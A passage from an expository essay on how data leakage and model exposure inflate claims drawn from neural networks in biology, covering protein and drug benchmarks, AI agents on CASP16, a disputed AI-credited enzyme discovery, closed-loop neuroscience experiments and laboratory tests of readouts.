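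They also published a new data set without overlap, in which the proteins within each part are dissimilar too. The best network reached 56 per cent on it. This result applies only to methods that use sequences alone, and methods that use three-dimensional structures may do better. The old networks can predict interactions for proteins like those in the training data, but so can simple methods such as random forests, which need far less computation.

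Suppose an analyst had looked inside one of these networks before anyone ran these tests, found a feature active on proteins with many partners, and concluded that these proteins have unusually sticky surfaces. The feature might instead have tracked how often laboratories had studied each protein. A test on a random tenth of the same database would still have supported the claim, because that tenth would have the same bias in which proteins were studied most.

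### Drugs and DNA

Overlap between training and test data has also raised the scores of programs that predict how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Many of these programs train on PDBbind, a collection of complexes (proteins with drug-like molecules attached) with measured binding strengths. They take their final test on a benchmark called CASF, which contains very similar complexes. In 2025, Graber and colleagues removed from the training data any complex that closely matched a test complex in its protein, its molecule and the way the two fit together. Leading programs did substantially worse after retraining on the cleaned data. A network that the team designed kept most of its accuracy, so the task seems to be learnable without the overlap.

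Runs N' Poses, a benchmark from the same year, tests how well programs such as AlphaFold 3 place small molecules on proteins. It uses about 2,600 structures published after the programs' training cut-offs, so none of them could have been in the training data. The programs still did much better on structures that resembled their training data, and the benchmark's developers concluded that the programs largely memorise positions from that data.

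The developers of hashFrag, a program for splitting DNA data into training and test sets, found the same pattern in networks that predict gene activity from DNA. A network's accuracy on a test sequence depended on how similar the sequence was to the training data. hashFrag finds related sequences across the whole genome and keeps them in the same set.

These three results are stronger evidence about the programs' average scores than about any one prediction. A program can be right about an unfamiliar protein, and copying from a related protein often gives the right answer. But the average score on a test full of relatives of the training proteins overstates how well a program will do on new drug targets, which drug developers often care about most.

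### Language models and the answers they may contain

The training set of a language model is harder to define. General-purpose models train on a large part of the public internet and on private data, and developers rarely publish a list of the data they used. Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also look up answers while they work.

Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, compared coding agents with and without access to databases of sequences and structures. They asked 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict protein structures from CASP16, the sixteenth round of the protein prediction contest, within a fixed time and without other neural networks such as AlphaFold. They scored the results with GDT_TS, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of a predicted structure lies close to the real one. The best agent, which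 used Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them.

More than half of the best agent's score therefore depended on the databases. The agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when a database contained a structure similar to the target, but averaged less than half its score when a search found none. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that people have greatly underestimated coding agents. The agents did use the databases skillfully, but the comparison gives little evidence that they can work out how an unfamiliar protein folds.

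Even in the test without databases, the agents' models may have been trained on some of the structures. The sixteenth round of CASP ran from May to August 2024 (CASP, 2024), so some structures may have become public before developers finished training the models. The low scores suggest that the models hadn't memorised the coordinates, but it would be hard to detect partial memory of a protein's family or general shape.

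A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology from limited descriptions, with training data but no internet access. The agents reproduced some tools well. Because the tools' public code was probably in the models' training data, they also checked for memorisation and found moderate evidence consistent with it, which varied between agents. One tool was not open source, so its code is less likely to have been in the training data, which makes it a useful comparison.

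### The dispute over an enzyme system

In September 2026, two groups disagreed about whether an AI system had made a discovery independently. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that agents running on its model Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

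Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to the company, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats and a further protein of unknown function as parts of the system. Human scientists then did laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that nobody yet knows what the system does, and that the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

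Days later, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times report, says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own. Mestre told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators.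 None of his results on the system was public before the announcement.

According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and earlier scientific knowledge than the announcement suggested.

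The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The two groups may have reached the same result on their own, as often happens when several teams can search the same data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Human guidance could also explain the match without any leak from Mestre's files, since Anthropic's paper has six authors and four are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas. Outsiders would need the agents' full instructions and logs to judge how much guidance the agents received, and an audit of the training data to rule out a leak.

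The dispute affects how strongly the two groups' agreement supports their interpretation of the sequences. If one group's work reached the other through the model or through people, the agreement is not independent confirmation. The repeats are in a database where anyone can check them, but the groups disagree about what the repeats do. Anthropic says that early experiments suggest the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Mestre told elDiarioAR that the enzymes are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template, and have nothing in common with CRISPR. Only new experiments can settle this, and their results don't depend on who noticed the repeats first.

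### How a readout inherits the model's exposure

An analyst can split her data correctly and still test a claim on people whose data helped produce it. Suppose developers trained a network on the diagnoses of 200 people and gave it to an analyst, who splits the same 200 people into two halves. She uses the first half to find the network's most important feature and work out what property it measures, then tests that property on the second half with a simple formula that doesn't involve the network.

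Her two halves don't overlap, but the network trained on both. Suppose it could have relied on any of 1,000 properties, none related to the disease, and settled on the one that best separated the 200 patients and controls. The best of 1,000 useless properties typically has a standardised difference of about 3.2 between patients and controls in the whole group. In the second half alone, its difference would average $3.2/\sqrt{2}\approx 2.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The usual one-sided test requires 1.645, so the useless property would pass about 80 per cent of the time, rather than the 5 per cent the analyst expects for a false claim.

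Removing the network from the final test doesn't make the held-out data independent, because the network had already influenced which claim she chose. The same problem arises if someone else trained the SAE or chose the layer using results from all 200 people.

Pretraining without labels is less of a problem, since it doesn't expose the diagnoses. It can still make a readout look more reliable than it is, because a probe may recover a property more accurately from sequences the model trained on than from new ones. If the pretraining data included samples from the test clinic, the model may also have learned features specific to that clinic.

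Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence between training and test cases as leakage when the claim is about data with the same dependence. For example, Rao and colleagues read contacts out of a protein language model that had trained on many relatives of the test proteins. That is legitimate for a claim about well-known protein families, since the method works by learning how relatives vary, but it doesn't show that the readout would work on a protein with no known relatives.

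An analyst has to ask what every network she uses was trained on, including any language model that names the features. HypotheSAEs used a language model to describe features in phrases about headlines, and that model may have been trained on articles about what makes people click. The held-out headlines still test whether a phrase is true, but a phrase the model recalled from an article isn't a new discovery.

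### Remedies and their limits

**Splitting by similarity.** Researchers group sequences, structures or molecules by similarity and put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. They have to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold, and may miss resemblance that the measure doesn't capture. For example, two proteins can fold into nearly the same shape although their sequences have little in common, so a split by sequence can put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

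The result also depends on the software. DataSAIL is a program that splits many kinds of data to minimise leakage. A 2026 *Addendum* to the article that introduced it compares its split of PINDER, a database of interacting proteins, with the split PINDER's developers made by comparing both sequences and structures. The developers' split, which was designed for this data, had less leakage, scoring 0.0068 against DataSAIL's 0.0140 on a scale where lower means less leakage.

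Splitting protein pairs so that no protein appears in both the training and test data means discarding some pairs. If researchers assign 80 per cent of proteins to training and 20 per cent to testing at random, only 64 per cent of random pairs have both proteins in the training group and 4 per cent have both in the test group. They have to discard the other 32 per cent, which have one protein in each group. Grouping related proteins can reduce the loss, but a strict split usually leaves less training data and a smaller test set.

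A strict split can also be harder than the claim requires. A laboratory that only wants to predict interactions for proteins in the training data would learn little from a test that excludes those proteins. It is better to report results on both strict and looser splits and say which one fits the claim.

Date cut-offs are easy to apply and imitate real use, in which researchers predict things they don't know yet. Runs N' Poses shows their main weakness, which is that structures published after the cut-off can still resemble older ones. The publication date may also be misleading, because a result can circulate in a preprint, a talk or a shared file for years before it enters a database. For a commercial language model, outsiders have to trust the developer's stated cut-off.

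**Searching the training data.** For each test item, researchers can find the most similar training item and report accuracy separately for close, distant and absent matches. Suppose that a model is right about 95 per cent of the test items with a close match and 55 per cent of the others. If 60 per cent of the items have a close match, its overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 55 = 79$$

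per cent, which describes neither group. Researchers can also let a simple program copy the answer from the closest match. Bernett and colleagues recommend reporting any improvement relative to baselines like this. If a network doesn't beat the copying program, there is little reason to think that it has learned more than how to find relatives. But researchers need access to the training data, and failing to find a match isn't proof that there is none, particularly when the information may be in a paraphrase or a table.

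Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers also fill in a "model info sheet", answering 21 questions to explain why each type of leakage is absent. This makes them consider sources of leakage they might have overlooked, but readers can't verify every answer, and nobody can rule out a source they don't know about.

The most reliable way to get independent data is to collect it after settling on the claim to be tested. In August 2026, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, to test programs that predict such structures (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). CASP goes further by using unpublished structures.

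Data collected after a network was trained can't have leaked into it, but they can share its training data's faults. If the same clinic stores the next 200 patients' blood in the same way, the new samples will have the same error. New protein structures may also belong to well-studied families, because laboratories tend to keep working on the proteins they know. Researchers testing a readout therefore need new cases that differ from the old ones in whatever might have misled the network, such as the storage times, the sequencing machine or the protein family. They also have to test promptly, because the data will no longer be new to the next model if its developers train on them.

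## Claims tested in new brain recordings

Neuroscientists can often collect new data the day after the first recording by showing the animal a new image. They can also use a neural network to design the image. Such an experiment is a closed loop with five steps.

1. Record the responses of neurons while an animal looks at images, or the responses of small patches of brain while a person listens to speech.
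2. Train a network to predict those responses.
3. Read out of the network what should activate a chosen neuron or patch most strongly.
4. Make a stimulus that fits the readout.
5. Present it to the same animal or person, and compare the response with the responses to other stimuli.

The last step is a prospective test, because nobody could have recorded a response to a stimulus that didn't exist yet. But it uses the same brain that supplied the training data, so it can't show whether other brains respond the same way.

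### Images designed for single neurons

According to the classical account, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to edges at a particular angle. Researchers usually represent such an edge with a Gabor patch, a small set of blurred stripes. Walker, Sinz and colleagues tested this account in five mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019).

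Each mouse saw 5,000 natural images for half a second each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained a network on the responses and chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, they synthesised an image to maximise the predicted response. Many of these images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of plain stripes.

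Over the following days, the same mice saw these images and several competing ones. Predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.68.

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the designed image | Of these, significant | Significantly stronger response to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
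| Best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

If these neurons preferred edges, the designed images shouldn't have beaten the Gabor patches so often. However, the last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The researchers also used the network to choose the best Gabor patch for each neuron, so if the network misjudged which patch a neuron preferred, the designed image was compared with a weaker patch than it should have been.

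Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, reported a similar experiment on V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. Their network had learned to recognise objects from more than a million labelled images, and they matched its units to neurons by comparing responses to the same images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later study of what appear to be the same recordings, describes 640 grey images of objects on random backgrounds, which three monkeys saw 31 to 51 times each.

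The team then designed images to push single neurons beyond their usual range of activity. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, these images made the monkeys' neurons about 40 per cent more active than natural images did. In a harder test, the team designed images to activate one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, which worked for most of the neurons tested. But the network's predictions were only about 54 per cent accurate for the designed images, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones, a drop that a held-out test on natural images alone would not have revealed.

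James DiCarlo, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the models were useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked. The experiment supports that, since the hypothesis taken from the model was a picture, which the researchers could test without saying what the neuron responded to. A picture is easy to test but hard to generalise from, because it doesn't show which of its properties matter.

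### Forecasts from digital twins

A digital twin is a neural network that imitates a particular set of neurons. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used digital twins to find out how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding strongly. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another but should each produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's response to its best image.

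That numerical forecast was slightly too high. Among 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response was 75 per cent of the response to the best image, which fell significantly short of the forecast. A smaller test on 149 neurons found almost the same average, 74 per cent, but the shortfall was not statistically significant. The larger test was more sensitive, which made it easier for the forecast to fail, as Meehl wanted.

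The near miss is still strong evidence that the digital twins had learned something about the neurons. Control images that differed from the best image by the same amount, but in random directions, produced much weaker responses. Ding and colleagues also noticed that, for many neurons, one part of the generated images could show any piece of a certain texture, while another part had to keep a fixed pattern. They suggest that these neurons help detect object boundaries.

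Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the main part of the network and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the network was as accurate as networks trained on one mouse, which needed more than an hour of data. It also predicted responses to moving stripes, flashing dots and other artificial stimuli, although it had been trained only on natural videos.

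These tests reduce the worry that a digital twin applies to only one animal, but they check its predictions, not a claim read out of it. Wang and colleagues went further. In three other mice, they measured the preferred directions and positions of about 30,000 neurons and compared them with those of the corresponding units in the network.

Ding and colleagues applied a foundation model to MICrONS, a data set that combines recordings from one mouse with a detailed map of the connections between its neurons. They found that neurons tolerated more variation in an image than the neurons that sent them signals did. Mapping the connections destroys the tissue, so testing the claim with new images requires another animal.

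Some recent studies have checked their designed images mainly against other networks. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke, Karantzas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many visual neurons in macaques are excited by one feature and suppressed by another. Recordings of responses to held-out natural images supported this, but for the synthesised images the researchers relied on networks trained separately to predict the same neurons' responses.

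*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) produced verbal descriptions of monkey neurons. A language model described the images that activated a neuron most and least, an image generator drew new pictures from the description, and a digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The study didn't show the pictures to a monkey, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns that the three networks may share biases and so agree about features common in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, regardless of what the neuron prefers. Random photographs did much worse than the new pictures in the same test, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

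### Generative causal testing

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), Antonello, Singh and colleagues also turned networks into verbal descriptions, but they tested the descriptions in people's brains. According to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the article.

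The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The scans divided the brain into small cubes called voxels, each 2.6 millimetres wide and containing a very large number of neurons.

1. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of stories in the scanner.
2. The researchers put transcripts of the stories through two language models, LLaMA and OPT, and recorded the activations for each word. For each voxel, they fitted a regression that predicts its response from the activations of the preceding eight seconds. This regression, called an encoding model, is accurate for many voxels but impossible to read.
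3. To find out what a voxel responds to, they ran its encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words. GPT-4 received 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest predicted responses and suggested five themes, such as "food preparation". It also wrote sentences on each theme, and the researchers kept the theme whose sentences produced the strongest predicted response.
4. They did this for 500 voxels per person, then ranked the voxels by stability, meaning how well the LLaMA and OPT versions of the encoding model agreed. From the 40 most stable, they picked 17 by hand to cover different themes.
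5. GPT-4 wrote stories of 17 paragraphs, each devoted to one voxel's theme.
6. The same three people read the stories in the scanner. A voxel passed if it responded more strongly to its own paragraph than, on average, to the other 16.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's signal, and it was statistically significant in each person. If the voxels were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 41 or more going up would be about 7 in a million. The voxels aren't fully independent, because they share stories and some themes overlap.

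An increase of 0.198 is small. To judge it, the researchers estimated a ceiling, the largest increase they could expect given the noise in fMRI and the errors of the encoding model:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{r_{\text{model}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{repeat}}}} \times d_{\text{predicted}}$$

Here $r_{\text{model}}$ is the correlation between the encoding model's predictions and the voxel's responses to the new stories, and $r_{\text{repeat}}$ measures how consistently the voxel responds when the person hears the same story again. $d_{\text{predicted}}$ is the increase the encoding model predicts. The encoding model sometimes predicts impossibly large responses, so the researchers first capped its predictions. For the "locations" voxel, the ceiling is $0.38/\sqrt{0.21}\times 1.08 \approx 0.90$.

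The article gives a ceiling between about 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels, but reports the calculation only for the second participant, who read the most stories. The table shows some of that person's voxels, with predictions capped at two standard deviations.

| Theme | Measured increase | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| Food preparation | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Locations | 0.46 | 0.90 |
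| Birthdays | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Hair and clothing | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Emotion | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Surprise | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| Average of all 17 voxels | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The average increase was about half the ceiling. With a looser cap of four standard deviations, the ceiling rises to 0.83 and the increase is 32 per cent of it. The ceiling estimate is also rough, since the "birthdays" voxel exceeded its ceiling.

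Antonello and colleagues mostly blame the failures on errors in the encoding models, because the paragraphs matched their themes and the encoding models predicted strong responses to them. Stability was the best guide to how a voxel would respond. Voxels on which the LLaMA and OPT versions agreed more tended to respond more strongly to their paragraphs.

### Known regions and new ones

The team then applied the method to eight regions that other scans had already located. All eight responded more strongly to their own paragraphs in the second participant. Some themes matched what neuroscientists believed, such as "body parts" for a region that responds to pictures of bodies. But a theme can pass this test without describing what neuroscientists think a region does, as "personal growth and reflection" did for the occipital face area.

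Three of the eight regions respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Stories written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers then looked for themes that would activate one region but not the other two, and had GPT-4 write new stories that left out the competing topics. In the second participant, this worked for two regions. "Location names" selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" selectively activated the parahippocampal place area. The theme for the occipital place area, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three.

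According to an appendix, all three regions could be separated in the third participant. Microsoft Research says the method "teased the three apart" but doesn't mention the failure. "Unappetizing foods" distinguishes one place area from its neighbours in these stories, but few people would accept it as an account of the area's function.

The first participant couldn't return for this experiment, so the researchers looked for unknown regions in two other participants by dividing the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, into circular candidate regions. The researchers kept the candidates with stable themes, grouped the themes into four categories (recognising someone, dialogue, times and measurements) and wrote stories for each category.

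| | Second participant | Third participant |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate regions | 582 | 535 |
| Candidates with stable themes | 73 | 128 |
| Significantly activated by the matching stories | 47 | 21 |
| Share of stable candidates | 64% | 16% |

The success rate should be calculated from the stable candidates, because the researchers had discarded the others before the test. It was 68 of 201, or 34 per cent, but the large gap between the two people makes any average unreliable. The candidates also seem to overlap heavily, so they can't be counted as separate discoveries. The article gives their mean size as 1,019 voxels, and unless that figure is a mistake, 582 separate regions would fill about ten litres, several times the volume of a brain. Candidates with the same theme often appeared in similar places in both brains, which is more persuasive evidence.

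The researchers also searched for stories that would separate five regions of the brain's language network, and found none. They take this as strong support for the view that the five regions do the same job. But the search could have missed a difference, since the same method separated the occipital place area in one participant but not in another.

### How severe the test was

Generative causal testing is one of the most complete tests of a readout so far. The researchers turned the readout into a claim in ordinary words, wrote new stories from it, and compared responses in a way that could have contradicted the claim. They built the encoding models from responses to speech, but participants read the new stories, so the effect can't depend on how particular words sound.

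The comparison was a weaker test than it could have been, because each theme predicted only the direction of the change. The encoding models also predicted its size, but their predictions were far too high. For the second participant, they predicted an average increase of 1.49 standard deviations, and the measured increase was 0.26. They were better at ranking the voxels, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and measured increases.

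The article mentions no preregistration. The second participant, who was also the pilot subject, read six stories while the others read two each, and supplied 14 of the 41 successes. GPT-4 wrote eight stories per person and the researchers kept the best, but the article doesn't say exactly how they ranked them. Ranking them by the encoding model's predictions would have been harmless, but ranking them by the scans would have inflated the results.

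The results don't depend on the pilot subject, though. In the other two people, 27 of 34 voxels responded more strongly to their own paragraphs, and the average increase was about 0.17 if every voxel counts equally. After the pilot, the team could have made the riskier prediction that the average in the next two people would be at least 0.13, half the pilot's figure, and it would have been correct.

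All 51 selected voxels had encoding models that predicted well, stable predictions and a hand-picked theme, so the 80 per cent success rate is an estimate for the most promising voxels in three people, not for the whole cortex.

If the themes had been wrong, about 25 of the 51 voxels would have responded more strongly to their own paragraphs, and the average increase would have been close to zero. A single theme fails when its voxel responds less to its own paragraph than to the others, as happened with "surprise". A claim that a region is special fails when its stories activate the neighbouring regions too, as happened with the occipital place area. Failures can be hard to interpret. For example, the first participant moved their head much more than the others, so a weak response could have been due to movement. Researchers would need to decide beforehand how much movement disqualifies a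 scan.

A theme that activates a voxel as predicted may not be the only one that would. Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the cortex is devoted to birthdays, and suspect that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about birthdays would activate it either way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing a story about a birthday spent alone with one about a wedding. The voxel should respond more to the first story if it is selective for birthdays, and more to the second if it is selective for social gatherings.

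When writing the stories, GPT-4 also received some of the phrases that the encoding model favoured, so the test wasn't purely of the theme. The team partly checked this with other voxels that had the same themes but weren't the source of the phrases. The average increase was 0.14 in these voxels and 0.19 in the targeted ones, so most of the effect seems to come from the theme.

In another experiment, the researchers tested two themes for the same voxel, and usually only one worked. So a scan can show that a plausible theme is wrong, but one theme rarely describes a voxel fully. A model based on the best single yes-or-no question about the text had about half the predictive accuracy of the full encoding model.

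Antonello and colleagues acknowledge that a different encoding model might also have suggested different, equally valid themes. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) found a related problem in digital twins of the mouse visual cortex, where a network's accuracy didn't fully determine how it represented images internally. Two networks that predict the same recordings equally well can therefore lead an analyst to different claims.

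## Claims tested on genes, proteins and molecules

Molecular biologists can test a readout much as neuroscientists do, by changing a DNA sequence or trying a new compound and measuring what happens. They also have large databases of labels, such as which parts of a protein bind metal, so an analyst can check a feature against them without doing an experiment. These labels only cover what biologists already know, so they can't confirm a feature that suggests something new. Most published readouts in this field have only been compared with labels, and very few have led to a laboratory test of something new.

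### Spacing rules for transcription factors

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Each recognises short sequences called motifs, and biologists suspected that the distance between motifs also affects binding. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) measured, to the exact base, where four transcription factors bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. They trained a network called BPNet to predict these binding patterns from stretches of 1,000 bases, then read the binding rules out of the network in four steps.

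1. An attribution method called DeepLIFT worked backwards through the network's layers and calculated how much each base contributed to the predicted binding.
2. A second program cut out the short stretches with high contributions, grouped similar ones and averaged each group into a motif. It found 51.
3. The researchers chose 11 representative motifs and mapped where they occur, which gave about 241,000 places in 148,000 regions of the genome.
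4. They used the network in place of an experiment to measure how the distance between two motifs changed the predicted binding.

The motifs came from inside BPNet, but the spacing rules came from the last step, which queries the network and uses only its outputs. One rule was that the factor Nanog prefers spacings of about 10.5 bases, one turn of the double helix. Another was that cooperation is often one-way, with one factor helping a second to bind but getting little help in return.

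On chromosomes 1, 8 and 9, which the researchers had set aside for testing, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

Some pairs of motifs repeatedly occur at exactly the same distance, mainly because retrotransposons (stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome) carried them along, so the spacing is not good evidence that cells need that distance. Of the 51 motifs, 18 were more than 40 bases long, and most of these overlapped repeated sequences, typically retrotransposons. DeepLIFT helped by showing which few bases in each copy contributed to binding. The copies probably also made the held-out test easier, because they occur on many chromosomes.

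Avsec and colleagues first checked their motifs against existing data. Other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2, two of the four factors, from stem cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. The affected regions contained more of BPNet's top-ranked motifs than top-ranked motifs from two standard programs.

Avsec and colleagues then ran a new experiment, using CRISPR to edit single bases in living cells. If factor A helps factor B bind but not the reverse, changing a base in A's motif should weaken the binding of both, while changing B's motif should weaken mainly B's. They report that the results confirmed this one-way cooperation. This is strong evidence for the edited sites, because the edited and unedited cells differ so little. A few edits can't test the preference for 10.5-base spacings as thoroughly, because that preference is a pattern across thousands of sites.

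Members of the BPNet team have since used the method on new data. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applied it to five other proteins in trophoblast stem cells, which give rise to the placenta. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* compared motifs from a network trained on DNA accessibility with those from a network trained on binding. Both networks used the same 154,827 regions, so the comparison can reveal faults in one kind of measurement but not peculiarities of those regions.

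### Substructures and a class of antibiotics

Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues searched for new antibiotics in work published online in December 2023. They measured how well about 39,000 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results to score 12 million other compounds.

For promising compounds, the team searched for the part of the molecule responsible for the high score. A program removed pieces of the molecule and had the network score what was left, until it found a small substructure that still scored well by itself, which they called a rationale. They claimed that compounds sharing a rationale form a class with antibiotic activity.

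The program never used the network's activations or weights, so the rationale is a summary of many outputs, not a readout of the network's internals. The same search would work on any model that scores molecules. But the rationale is more general than any single output, because it covers a whole class of compounds, including some that nobody has made.

The researchers obtained and tested 283 compounds. Those in a class suggested by a rationale were more likely to be active than the others. One class worked against antibiotic-resistant strains, including MRSA, and reduced infections in mice. The test was prospective because the networks had scored the compounds before anyone on the team measured them. The rationales were useful for choosing compounds, though not every compound with a rationale was active.

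The networks predicted whether the compounds work, and separate experiments were needed to find out how. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong said there was "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton gradient across the membrane, which bacteria use for energy. The team passed its findings to the nonprofit Phare Bio, which planned to study the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

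### Missing labels in protein databases

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on each layer of a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 kinds of label from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins. For each label, they picked the best feature using 25,000 proteins, then scored it on another 25,000.

Their score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a feature's activations that fall on labelled amino acids) with recall $R$ (the share of the labelled material that it finds):

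$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One feature activates on two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1 per cent of the labelled amino acids, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised the recall and the F1 to 1. This method is sensible for features that detect a small part of a domain, but a high score doesn't show that a feature represents the whole domain.

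With this score, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label (F1 above 0.5 in both halves of the data), compared with at most 46 individual neurons. When the researchers shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs, no feature matched any biological label, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. This control is important because SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as trained ones on several common tests (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). But proteins from the same family could appear in both halves of the data, so the scores may be lower for unfamiliar families.

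Simon and Zou then looked at proteins that strongly activated a feature but lacked the expected label. One feature marks a position in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. For the exception, they found a Nudix motif recorded in another database, InterPro. A feature for a family of protein-cutting enzymes led them to another missing label in the same way.

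In these examples, unexpected activations correctly predicted labels missing from Swiss-Prot, but the biology was already known. InterPro's family assignments, like copied database labels, are based mostly on sequence comparison, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. InterPro confirmed that the protein contained the motif, but not that the motif was at the position the feature marked. Simon and Zou give examples but don't report how often an unexpected activation turned out to be a missing label, so readers can't tell how reliable the method is.

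A third feature activates on bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these enzymes have no labelled binding sites, but Simon and Zou used the labels of one that does to suggest where others bind their sugar and magnesium. They say these sites still need validation. A laboratory could change the suggested amino acids and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) write that it is still difficult to tell which features are reliable enough to label proteins. They propose checking each feature against more than 20 databases and comparing the local structures of the proteins it activates on. These checks would remove many bad features before anyone paid for an experiment.

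*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) used SAEs to study what makes nanobodies, small antibody fragments, resist heat. The features included known stabilising parts, such as disulfide bonds, and amino acids not previously linked to stability, which the paper describes as candidates. The next step would be to test each candidate directly by measuring the melting temperature with and without it.

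### A feature for viral DNA in a genome model

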